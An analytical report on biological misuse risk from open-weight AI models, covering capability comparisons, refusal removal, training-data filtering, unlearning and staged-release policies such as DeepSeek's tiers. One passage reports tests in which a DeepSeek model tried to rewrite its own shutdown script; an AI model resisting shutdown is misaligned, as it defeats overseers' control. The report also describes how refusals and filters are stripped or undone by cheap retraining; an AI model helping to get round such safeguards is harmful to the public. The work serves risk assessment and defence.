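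The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model. *CAISI's Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judges it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2. CAISI did not report a separate biology test, but it used two general science tests that include biology questions.

| Model | Weights | FrontierScience | GPQA Diamond |
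|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | closed | 83.0% | 92.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 79.5% | 90.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 79.0% | 95.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 74.5% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | 73.5% | 90.4% |

The gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on FrontierScience is 4.5 points. The two scores have standard errors of 3.1 and 2.9 points, so the standard error of the difference is

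√(3.1² + 2.9²) = 4.2 points,

and a gap of 4.5 could easily be chance. GPQA Diamond can't separate the models well either, because all five are close to the top of the scale. The scores are consistent with open models being nearly level in science. They are also consistent with a modest gap.

CAISI's findings on refusals differ somewhat from SaferAI's. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models. The two organisations used different questions, and CAISI's were presumably more likely to trigger a refusal. CAISI graded the answers for completeness but did not check whether they were correct. It also left the model's trained refusals in place. CAISI notes that people can remove these refusals, so its results are a minimum for how readily the model would help a determined user.

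Guerra told RAND that the open-weight models in her team's study had abilities "quite comparable" to those of leading closed models. She gave no scores or model names in the interview, and the phrase could describe models several months apart. She also said it is very hard to test how much a model would help with an attack from start to finish.

How far an open model lags depends partly on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in June 2026, about two months after SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5. It scored about two points higher than GPT-5.5 on the VCT and about nine points higher on World-Class Bio, a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. An open model that matched GPT-5.5 would have been slightly behind GPT-5.6 Sol on practical virology and much further behind on the rarest knowledge. The gap in practical virology would probably matter more to a novice, and the gap in rare knowledge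 more to an expert.

NTI expects the difference between open and proprietary systems to grow as developers depend more on data that others lack. That could hold back open models in specialised biological design. It seems less likely to limit how well they explain ordinary laboratory work, since much of the relevant knowledge is already in published text.

These results suggest that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones in biology by months rather than years. There is less evidence on biology than on general ability, because few organisations have published direct comparisons of biological skill.

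Even a six-month lag between open and closed models weakens the argument that OpenAI used for gpt-oss. OpenAI started treating its leading models as High in biology in July 2025, so an open model about as capable as a closed one from December 2025 has probably passed that level, unless it is unusually weak in biology. Its developer could still argue that it adds little to other open models, but not, with much confidence, that it falls below High. Wallace and colleagues wrote that even small open models might eventually reach High, and that safe releases would then require new methods, such as training that makes a model hard to alter, and better defences against biological threats.

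### One model family in 37

Few developers publish anything as thorough as the gpt-oss study. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews how developers evaluated the open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It argues that developers mostly rely on methods designed for closed models, which fail to account for the distinct risks of open weights, and proposes four other approaches. Of the 37 model families reviewed, one had published evaluations that used all four approaches, and most had none that used any.

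The finding is about how well developers test their models, and a model family can fail every criterion without being dangerous. But the developer of an open-weight model usually has not published the evidence an official would need to determine whether the model could help someone misuse biology.

Cost is part of the reason. OpenAI had the staff, computing power and private biology data to imitate a well-funded attacker, resources that a university group or small company lacks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that tests involving deliberate changes to a model are particularly hard to run at scale because each one requires further training. There are also thousands of models to test, since other people keep publishing altered copies.

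A smaller developer can still learn a good deal about the worst case by testing a refusal-free copy of its model with ordinary tools. In the gpt-oss study, removing refusals and adding a browser accounted for most of the gain in biology. The developer could also share the work with an outside evaluator. The expensive extra training matters most for models that already score close to a level the developer would consider unacceptable.

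### Signs of an inadequate test

A test can make a capable model look harmless by counting refusals as wrong answers. In SecureBio's test of knowledge about human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions but did better than GPT-5.5 on the ones it answered. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7%. Suppose that a model refuses nine questions in ten and gets 70% of the rest right. If the evaluator marks every refusal as an error,

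score = 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%.

If the model's weights were public, someone could remove the refusals and might get a model that scores close to 70%. SecureBio therefore also reports scores for only the questions that a model answered. Those scores are more informative, but the answered questions may be easier than the refused ones. The developer of an open-weight model can avoid this problem by testing a copy that doesn't refuse.

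A high refusal rate can overstate how often a model withholds help. On one planning task in ABLE, GPT-5.5 began every response with a refusal but often went on to research an "alternative" that met many of the original task's criteria. An evaluator who counted only the opening sentences would have recorded a 100% refusal rate, so the rest of each response has to be read or graded too.

A score can also mislead readers when they have nothing to compare it with. Experts average 22% on the VCT, for example, so a score of 52% is much better than it sounds. The comparison should include the best open-weight models available when the developer makes its decision, and the evaluator should give every model similar tools. SecureBio now publishes results for models from nine companies, all tested with identical settings.

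The number of questions matters when scores are close. On the 101 text-only VCT questions, a score of 40% has a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 101) = 9.6 percentage points

in either direction, if the questions are a random sample of those the evaluator could have asked. Giving two models the same questions makes the comparison between them more precise than this, and so does averaging several tests. Even so, a lead of 3 to 5 points, like the one gpt-oss had over DeepSeek's model, is weak evidence that one model is better than the other.

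Evaluators should report how they ran the model, because a hosted version's refusals may come from the host's filters rather than the model itself. CAISI avoided those filters by downloading GLM-5.2 and running it on its own servers. It used a compressed version, which takes less memory, and first checked that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores. Without such a check, a mistake in the setup can make the model seem less capable than it is.

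Finally, developers may test a different version of a model from the one they release. OpenAI tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss and said that the final one had similar abilities. Such versions are often similar, but small differences can add up. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on World-Class Bio in SecureBio's testing, while SecureBio's later report implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5. Changes to the model or to the test could explain the difference. A developer that can't withdraw its model should repeat the most important tests on the final weights before publishing them.

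## Filtering hazardous knowledge out before release

Removing a model's refusals helps an attacker only if the hazardous knowledge is in the weights. Data filtering leaves hazardous material out of the training data so that the model does not learn it. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from EleutherAI, a nonprofit that develops open models, points out that a model which doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help a bomb-maker, even if it never refuses. Attackers can't undo filtering by removing refusals, though they can try to put the missing knowledge back.

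### Refusing, forgetting and never learning

Unlearning trains a finished model further to try to remove its knowledge of a particular subject, which refusal training leaves in place. One of the stronger methods, circuit breaking, trains the model to process harmless texts as before, but to process hazardous ones in a way unrelated to how it used to. This scrambles its answers on the hazardous subject.

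Unlearning has mostly failed to last. Inventors of unlearning methods often report that their methods withstand thousands of examples of further training. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that when other researchers test them, even the best survive only several hundred training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after the model reads a batch of text. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suspect in *Deep Ignorance* that training a finished model rarely changes how it stores what it knows, so a little more training brings the unlearned knowledge back.

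The researchers also tried teaching a model false biology, reasoning that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than gaps in its knowledge. This didn't work, and the false documents often raised the model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge, perhaps because they made it more familiar with the vocabulary.

### Screening the training data

O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on the same text with documents on dual-use biology removed. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, about a four-hundredth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

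The researchers screened the training documents in two stages. First, software searched each document for words on a list that a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on dual-use biology. More than 90% of the documents contained too few of these words to raise concern and went straight into the training data. A small AI classifier then checked whether each remaining document was about hazardous biology or just used similar words. Because searching for words takes little computing and the classifier had few documents to process, the whole screening used only 0.83% as much computing as training the model. It took about a day and a half on 80 data-centre graphics cards.

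The stronger of the two filters skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the word list caught. That was 8.42% of the main training text and 9.36% of a smaller, more specialised set that the models read last. The weaker filter treated the main text in the same way but used the classifier on the final set, where it removed only 4.96% of the documents. The classifier therefore cleared

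(9.36 − 4.96) / 9.36 = 47%

of the documents that the word list had caught there. If its judgements were right, nearly half of what the stronger filter removed from that set was harmless.

### What the filtered models didn't know

The main test was WMDP-Bio, which has four-option multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Guessing should give 25%, but always picking the longest answer gives 46%, so a model can do well without knowing much biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two harder versions. In one, they dropped every question that other models could answer from the options alone. In the other, the model had to rate each answer separately instead of seeing all four together.

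On the first version, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than a model treated with circuit breaking. On the second, they scored about the same as random guessing. They lost little or nothing on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge, including school and college biology.

The test that found knowledge of ordinary biology intact after filtering left out virology and medical genomics, because those questions overlapped with the hazardous ones. That was reasonable for the researchers' purpose, but it means they didn't measure the loss to people who work in those fields, who are the most likely to notice it.

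Even the unfiltered model had learned little hazardous biology. To save computing power, the researchers stopped training it once it passed 50% on the standard WMDP-Bio test, only slightly above the score from always picking the longest answer. The experiment shows that filtering can keep a small model from learning a subject, but not whether it would work for a model that reasons well enough to work out the missing information.

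### Training the knowledge back in

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the missing subject, as an attacker might, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models improved but remained well below the unfiltered one. The safeguards applied after training had failed at least ten times sooner. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. Users who adapt a filtered model are therefore less likely to undo its safeguard by accident.

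This was the strongest tamper resistance that anyone had shown for an open-weight language model, meaning that the safeguard held up unusually well against deliberate changes to the weights. But it is small in absolute terms. The attack used

305 million / 550 billion = 0.06%

as much text as the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack would cost about $50. They also read the result less favourably, as evidence that this much training is enough to recover what the model lost. On either reading, the price of computing would deter almost nobody.

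O'Brien and colleagues concede this, and suggest that an attacker would struggle more to find good training text. The WMDP project, which included the documents they used, cost more than $200,000. Genuinely hazardous material should be harder to collect, because the collector has to recognise it. This difficulty would probably stop a novice working alone, but a novice could still download a copy that somebody more skilled had already retrained, just as people now download copies whose refusals have been removed. There is little evidence so far about how hard the text is to collect, and *Open Technical Problems* lists this as an unanswered question.

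### Filtered models that can search

A filtered model can still use hazardous text that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, then asked the models each question with and without the summary. With the summary, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this at first, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

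The paper played this down in a footnote, arguing that anyone who can give a model a search tool can also search for themselves, so the model would add little. O'Brien (2026), in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, now thinks he based this argument too heavily on the chatbots of 2025. He writes that he already knew how to program and still gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run his experiments day and night. The computer trial by Zhang and colleagues also counts against the footnote, since novices with models did much better than novices with only a search engine. O'Brien worries that his paper made filtering look better than it is, and says filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models.

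Models now routinely search the web, so a user may not even have to find the relevant page. The remaining benefit of filtering depends on how much background knowledge a model needs to search well. For example, a model trained on no text about brewing can still find and summarise a page on why a batch of beer has stopped fermenting. But it may be unable to tell which of ten pages to trust, or to recognise that the cold garage the user mentioned in passing is the likely cause.

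Human experts search more effectively in their own field than outsiders do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* suggests that the same may be true of models, but identifies no direct test of this in large ones. In principle, it would be fairly simple to give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same search tool and compare them on a long, realistic task. Until then, developers can't assume that a filter that works on a closed-book test will also work when the model can search the web.

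Filtering is probably most effective at keeping a model from supplying knowledge that is scattered or hard to find, and least effective for facts that any search would turn up. It is also more effective for a small model that runs offline. A user who connects a private model to a search engine gives up some privacy, because the search company can record the queries. The user could avoid this by saving the documents first, but would have to know which ones to save.

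### Why results for language models vary

In a similar experiment at Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). This reduced the models' margin over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, and the models kept their useful abilities. If guessing scored 25% and the unfiltered model scored 55%, for example, the filtered model would score about 45%, keeping most of its advantage over guessing.

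OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, but *Open Technical Problems* counts that filter as ineffective, citing OpenAI's own worst-case study. Nobody outside the company can say why it failed where the others worked, because OpenAI hasn't published how much data it removed or how.

How well filtering works may depend partly on what a developer tries to remove. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. It seems to work poorly for general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. In some studies, models trained without toxic text were easier to prompt into bad behaviour than models trained with it, possibly because they had never learned to recognise it.

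Filtering may also work better on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found this pattern when they filtered out medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model was as weak in medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. This is encouraging, because larger models could have learned more from whatever slipped through, but the largest model they tested had only 1.8 billion weights.

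A reader who replied to O'Brien on LessWrong raised the harder objection that a clever enough model might work out the missing knowledge from ordinary chemistry and biology. The reader argued that the only way to prevent this would be to make the model worse at reasoning or at science in general. The models in these experiments are too weak to settle the question. The experiments show that filtering can work on small models, but they are poor evidence about the models that worry officials most, which are hundreds of times larger and much better at reasoning.

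### Evo 2 and other biological models

Biological models need separate treatment because users usually give them DNA, RNA or protein sequences instead of requests in ordinary language, so there is no stated purpose for the model to refuse. Most are open-weight and fairly small, which makes them easy to share and change. Data filtering has become the usual safeguard.

Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, is a model trained on DNA from across the living world. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans and other animals, plants and fungi. According to *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025), the developers did this to reduce the risk that someone would use the model to design a harmful virus. The exclusion made Evo 2 poor at predicting how mutations affect these viruses,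 and presumably less useful to people who study them for good reasons.

Wei and colleagues found that outsiders could sometimes recover the excluded abilities with modest resources. They measured how well Evo 2 ranked mutations by their effect, on a scale from 0 (no relation to laboratory results) to 1 (a perfect match). The model scored 0.034 as released and 0.164 after they altered it. The second score is close to that of ESM-2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses. They also found signs that Evo 2 had learned some of the missing ability from the remaining data.

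A score of 0.164 is still low. Maiwald and colleagues note that ESM-2 does relatively badly on viruses compared with other protein models, so matching it is not much of an achievement. Wei and colleagues say that their findings do not show a real-world threat. They tested one filtered model and had no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so they couldn't tell how much the filter had weakened the model.

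Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, solved that problem by training both versions themselves. They built protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, and trained some of them without viral proteins. Filtering hurt the larger models more. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered models gained 0.196 on a similar measure of mutation effects in viral proteins, while the filtered ones gained 0.071, about a third as much. For other proteins, the unfiltered models gained 0.232 and the filtered ones 0.231.

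Further training restored the missing performance at every model size, for less than $80 even with the largest model. The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. At the sizes tested, the cost is no obstacle to anyone who knows how to train a model. The estimate leaves out the work of finding and preparing the data, but most of the relevant protein data is public.

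These figures are also averages. Most of the drop came from one family of viruses, which the unfiltered models had been unusually good at, and the filter made almost no difference for some other families. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and tested only one design. They measured skill with viral proteins, and nobody has yet worked out how changes in such scores relate to the danger of misuse.

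### Restricting the data

If people can cheaply train the knowledge back in, another option is to restrict the data they would need. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may have to control access to the models or to the most sensitive data. They cite *Securing dual-use pathogen data of concern*, a 2026 proposal by Doni Bloomfield and colleagues to restrict such data. The Maiwald results give the proposal some support, because the filtered models lost ability mostly on the virus families missing from their training data and did not easily make up for it with what they had learned about other families.

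But Evo 2's recovered abilities carried over between closely related viruses, so a list that named single species would probably leave gaps. Downloaded data is also as hard to recall as downloaded weights, so restrictions would work better on unpublished measurements than on sequences that have been in public databases for years.

Some biological data is becoming harder to get anyway. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) describes a shift towards private datasets, which drug companies use to train models they don't share. A White House order of November 2025, meant to advance American capabilities in AI and biology, requires "uniform and stringent" processes for giving outside collaborators access to data, which could make some government-sponsored work less open. Restricting data can keep dangerous abilities out of open models, but it also keeps out useful ones, and Teran notes that private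 data makes it harder for outsiders to see what the private models can do.

### How broad to make the filter

A broad filter removes a lot of harmless text because hazardous documents are rare. Take a million documents, of which 1,000 are hazardous. (The numbers are invented.) A filter that catches 95% of the hazardous ones and wrongly removes 1% of the others would take out

950 hazardous documents and 9,990 harmless ones,

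and miss 50. More than ten harmless documents disappear for every hazardous one, even though the filter is right about 99% of the time. A stricter filter would miss fewer than 50 but remove even more that is harmless.

Filters can remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford found that this weakened the unwanted ability just as much, with less harm to useful knowledge. A long review of vaccine research, for example, could stay in the training data without its few sensitive passages.

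For protein models, broader filtering brought diminishing returns. Maiwald and colleagues compared a filter that removed only proteins from viruses that infect people with one that removed all viral proteins and their close relatives. In models with 650 million weights, the broad filter removed 42 times as many entries, but the loss of skill with viral proteins was only about 60% greater. Neither filter noticeably harmed the models' work on other proteins, so the drawback of the broad filter falls mainly on people who study viruses.

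Filtering can remove basic, useful biology. One sample question in WMDP-Bio is about which viruses are good at carrying genes into cells, which anyone developing a gene therapy needs to know. Vaccine and antiviral researchers need much of the same material. A laboratory could make up for some of the loss by giving a filtered model papers from its own collection, which works for the same reason that an attacker's search tool does, but the model would still be a weaker assistant on problems that no paper covers.

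Some researchers are trying to train models so that hazardous knowledge collects in a small, separate set of weights. The developer could then delete those weights from the public version and keep the complete model for users it trusts.

### Which developers have filtered their models

By August 2025, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content out of training data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none had said precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the effect.

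The clearest recent case, Kimi K3.1 Pro, concerns hacking. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and simulated practice tasks, while trying to keep its general programming skill. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Successes were therefore about a tenth lower, and failures doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures. The filtered model still did better than its predecessor, so the model people could download became more capable despite the filtering.

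O'Brien considers the results weak and fears that companies will treat filtering as a complete solution. Another LessWrong user, having seen hardly any open-model developers discuss filtering, asked him which companies were doing that. Both could be right. No developer of a leading open-weight model released in 2026 seems to have published evidence of filtering for biology.

### Who draws up the list, and who can check it

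Filtering requires someone to decide what counts as hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they avoided this decision by using an existing test as their target. Commercial developers make the decision privately, and they have a reason to filter narrowly, because a broad filter loses them customers in medicine and biotechnology. They can then announce a safeguard that does very little.

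Government biosecurity agencies already keep lists of dangerous organisms and would be natural advisers on what to filter. But a detailed public list of sensitive documents would show an attacker what to read. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their collection of removed documents as a precaution. A sensible compromise would be for developers to publish the categories they filtered and the share of text they removed, and show the documents only to vetted reviewers. Reviewers should include people who work on vaccines, since they are the most likely to notice what a filter has removed by mistake.

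An outsider who wants to know whether a developer filtered hazardous knowledge out of a model usually has to test the model. The evaluator can start by putting hazardous questions to a copy that doesn't refuse them. A low score could just mean that the model is weak at biology in general, so the evaluator can compare it with the model's results on ordinary biology. The evaluator should also test how quickly training brings the knowledge back, because a model that regains it after very little training probably had it all along.

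The best evidence of a filter's effect is a comparison with an unfiltered model that is otherwise the same. Moonshot reported such a comparison for hacking. Training a second full-sized model just for this purpose would be very expensive, but a developer could apply the same filter to small models and let outsiders test those. The effect at full size would remain uncertain.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* also discusses proof of training, cryptographic methods that would let a developer show that a model went through a particular process without revealing the data. These methods could show that a developer ran the filter it described, but reviewers would still have to find out whether the filter removed the right material.

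## Staged release and restricted access

In a staged release, a developer widens access to a model in steps and checks the results before each new step. This gives a developer that doubts its safeguards an option between keeping the model secret and publishing the weights. One step is often managed access, in which the developer gives the model only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

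### From internal use to published weights

| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer can learn | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Its own staff | What the model can do, with and without refusals | Yes, unless someone steals the weights |
| Outside testers | A few invited specialists | What its own staff missed | Yes |
| Managed access | Approved organisations | How the model performs on real projects | Mostly |
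| Hosted service | Almost anyone with an account | How strangers use the model and try to get past its safeguards | Mostly |
| Published weights | Anyone with suitable machines | Whatever other people choose to report | No |

During internal use, a developer can study abilities that it would never offer the public. For example, OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals at this stage. But staff tend to test for problems they already have in mind, so outside specialists often find other problems.

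Managed access shows whether a model is useful in working laboratories, but it provides little evidence about attackers because the developer tries to keep them out.

The public first uses the model when it becomes a hosted service. Anthropic could describe its five biological cases only because it could monitor its service. At this stage a developer can still add a filter, close accounts or withdraw the model, but it can't take back answers the model has already given. Competitors may have trained their own models on those answers.

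A hosted stage also tests the model together with filters that downloaded copies lack. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes tests by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the service's filters and 12% with them. The tests didn't concern biology, but filters could also make a hosted model look safe in that area. A developer can partly correct for this by privately running the blocked requests on the unfiltered model and reading the answers.

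### GPT-2

The best-known staged release is that of GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. When OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, it published a version with 124 million weights but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use it to produce spam and fake news in bulk. The company released versions with 355 million weights in May and 774 million in August, then the full model in November.

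During the staged release, researchers at Cornell, one of OpenAI's university partners, asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10, the August version 6.72 and the May version 6.07, so most of the worrying ability was public before the last stage. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but considered it too unreliable to use alone.

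In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then other developers had released larger models, and two graduate students had spent about $50,000 training their own copy of the full GPT-2, which they published. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule so that future developers would have a complete example of a staged release.

The absence of misuse doesn't show that delaying the largest version of GPT-2 prevented it, because the model may never have been dangerous. At the time, some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. The delay did give outsiders time to study the smaller versions first.

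OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, publishing a larger model each time. It could have stopped after any stage, but it couldn't have withdrawn the models it had already published. Developers now more often widen access to a single model, which they control until they publish the weights.

### Why the last step is different

A developer can correct a mistake at every stage of a staged release except the last, when it publishes the weights. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. People discovered after its release that it could produce sexual images of children. Its distributor eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate widely.

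Evidence that justifies a hosted launch may be too weak to justify publishing a model's weights. A developer that is fairly sure of its model can launch a hosted service, watch closely and correct its mistakes. Before publishing the weights, it also has to consider mistakes it could not correct afterwards.

The developer also stops seeing how people use the model, although outsiders can now examine the weights and report what they find.

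### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek used to publish its leading models routinely. Transformer criticised the company in December 2025 because the documentation for its V3.2 model mentioned no pre-release safety tests. The company may have run some privately, since SCMP's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* (2025) cites a source who said it had tested earlier models internally. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors as recently as July 2026 that the company would open even its most powerful models, according to AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*.

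On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a new policy. The company still favours open weights, but it now decides separately whether to offer each model through its website and programming interface and whether to publish the weights, so it can offer a model without publishing its weights.

DeepSeek's release policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. In each area, evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do so, and whether the safeguards available in that form of release reduce the risk to an acceptable level. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that before a model is released for download, evaluators must test it without the safeguards used in DeepSeek's hosted service.

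DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed ones, and uses the results to place it in one of three tiers for each risk area.

| Tier | How the model compares in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | The standard evaluation, including tests without the service's filters |
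| L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but weaker than the leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with the leading closed models or ahead of them | A red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, an internal record of that margin, and the committee's approval |

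A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after the company applies its safeguards. At L2, DeepSeek prioritizes safeguards that still work after release. A model that reaches L3 in even one area faces the strictest conditions.

The journalist 程 (2026) writes in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that evaluators have to record how severe and how likely a harm would be, how uncertain they are and why, and how much the model adds to the existing risk and to the cumulative risk. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not proceed with that release. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) says that the company can then pause, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability.

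The ethics committee has at least seven members from teams that include management, safety, law and product development, and it can invite outside experts. The people who evaluate models must be organisationally independent of those who manage releases. Each model's documentation must name the risks DeepSeek evaluated, summarise the results and explain the decision to publish. Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI* also reports that DeepSeek will review the policy at least once a year.

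### A model that leads only in biology

Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that a model can be weaker overall than the leading models and still have a worrying ability in one area. Suppose DeepSeek trained a model mostly on scientific papers and tested it in all four areas. The scores are invented, and a higher score means more ability to cause harm.

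| Risk area | New model | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 41 | 55 | 70 | L1 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 58 | 50 | 56 | L3 |
| Harmful manipulation | 38 | 52 | 60 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 44 | 57 | L1 |

Under the policy, the new model's biology score puts it in L3. DeepSeek could not publish the weights without documenting a safety margin, but it could still offer the model on its own service, with filters for dangerous biology, if the hosted version passed a separate review. A policy based on average scores would let DeepSeek publish the model under the ordinary rules, because it averages about 42, compared with about 50 for the best open-weight model.

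Suppose it can't document one and tries to remove the ability instead. The revised model scores 53 in biology and falls to L2. The committee could approve this version, but should first ask how easily further training could restore the score to 58. If that takes a day and costs $50, the revised model is hardly safer than the original.

Six months later, the best open-weight model scores 60 in biology and the best closed one scores 66. The original model is exactly as capable as before and still scores 58, but that score now puts it in L1. DeepSeek would no longer need a red-line analysis to publish the weights it withheld in the summer.

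### Weaknesses in the tiers

Withholding a model that scores 58 achieves little once people can download one that scores 60. But the tiers don't show whether either model is safe, and small increases in ability can add up over successive releases. DeepSeek's evaluators have to record cumulative risk, which might reveal this buildup. It would be safer to require a red-line analysis for any model above a fixed level of biological ability, regardless of what rival models can do.

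L2 may also be too lenient, because a model can be weaker than today's best closed models and still have passed OpenAI's High level in biology. DeepSeek would have to do a red-line analysis for such a model, but the descriptions of L2 don't include the documented margin that L3 requires.

Small measurement errors could determine a model's tier. The hypothetical model leads the best closed one by only two points, which is well within the margin of error on a test like the VCT. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. Its evaluators can therefore treat a near tie as a tie, but they can also choose the lower tier when the company wants to publish.

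If DeepSeek compares its model with leading closed models by testing them through their public services, refusals will lower their scores and make them look weaker than they are. DeepSeek's own model would then reach L3 sooner, so this error makes the policy stricter.

Testing a model without the service's filters is better than testing the finished chatbot, but the model still has its trained refusals. The policy would be more convincing if it also required tests of a copy that doesn't refuse, like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

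DeepSeek also sets its own red lines, tests its own models and appoints the committee, which includes people from the teams that build and sell its products. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that such promises will always hold when they conflict with commercial interests. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess one of its models in 2026, which is a good sign, but it can choose a different evaluator next time.

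DeepSeek also does not promise to publish its full analysis of an L3 model's safety margin. Outsiders may learn that the company found a margin, but not how wide it is or how it was measured. Some of the details could be hazardous, but DeepSeek could still show the full analysis to a vetted reviewer and publish the reviewer's conclusion.

Despite these faults, DeepSeek's policy is more careful than the usual practice. Most developers of open-weight models have published no comparable evaluation, and DeepSeek has given outsiders standards to hold it to. But nobody outside the company yet knows how it will treat a commercially valuable model that is close to a red line.

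### GPT-Rosalind-6

Managed access is the best alternative to open weights for many biologists when the public versions of closed models refuse to help with their work. OpenAI released one example, GPT-Rosalind-6, on 30 October 2026. According to Infobae, it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, the company's main model. OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who may use it.

On a biological-risk knowledge test developed with Gryphon Scientific, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. OpenAI scored each model's most common answer from 32 attempts and gave no credit for refusals. Astra got 63.3% right and Rosalind 78.3%. Because the two models have identical weights, Rosalind has no extra knowledge, and most of the 15-point difference presumably comes from questions that Astra could have answered but refused.

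Approved users still don't get unlimited help. OpenAI says the model refuses requests to make biological weapons, and that on a test of such requests it refused about five times as often as the previous version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which refused 1.8%. The new version is also much better at ordinary research. Its score on tasks supplied by working scientists rose from 44.0% to 61.3%, and its success rate at analysing genomic data rose from 16.7% to 37.7%. These are OpenAI's own figures, and the genomics test used a different setup from the one customers get.

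OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to estimate how well GPT-Rosalind-6 might do if it never refused. The score was 85.0%, above the 80% that the company uses as a sign of High ability. The model passed the High mark on three of four such tests, so OpenAI treats it as High in biology. The company considers the model capable of helping a novice do serious harm, and is giving selected customers easier access to it.

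To get access, an organisation must show that it has a legitimate mission in the life sciences, a credible use for the model, and proper control over who uses it. Government bodies apply separately and may use the model only for approved work in biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence. Customers must have a qualified person review the results before they influence an experiment or a publication.

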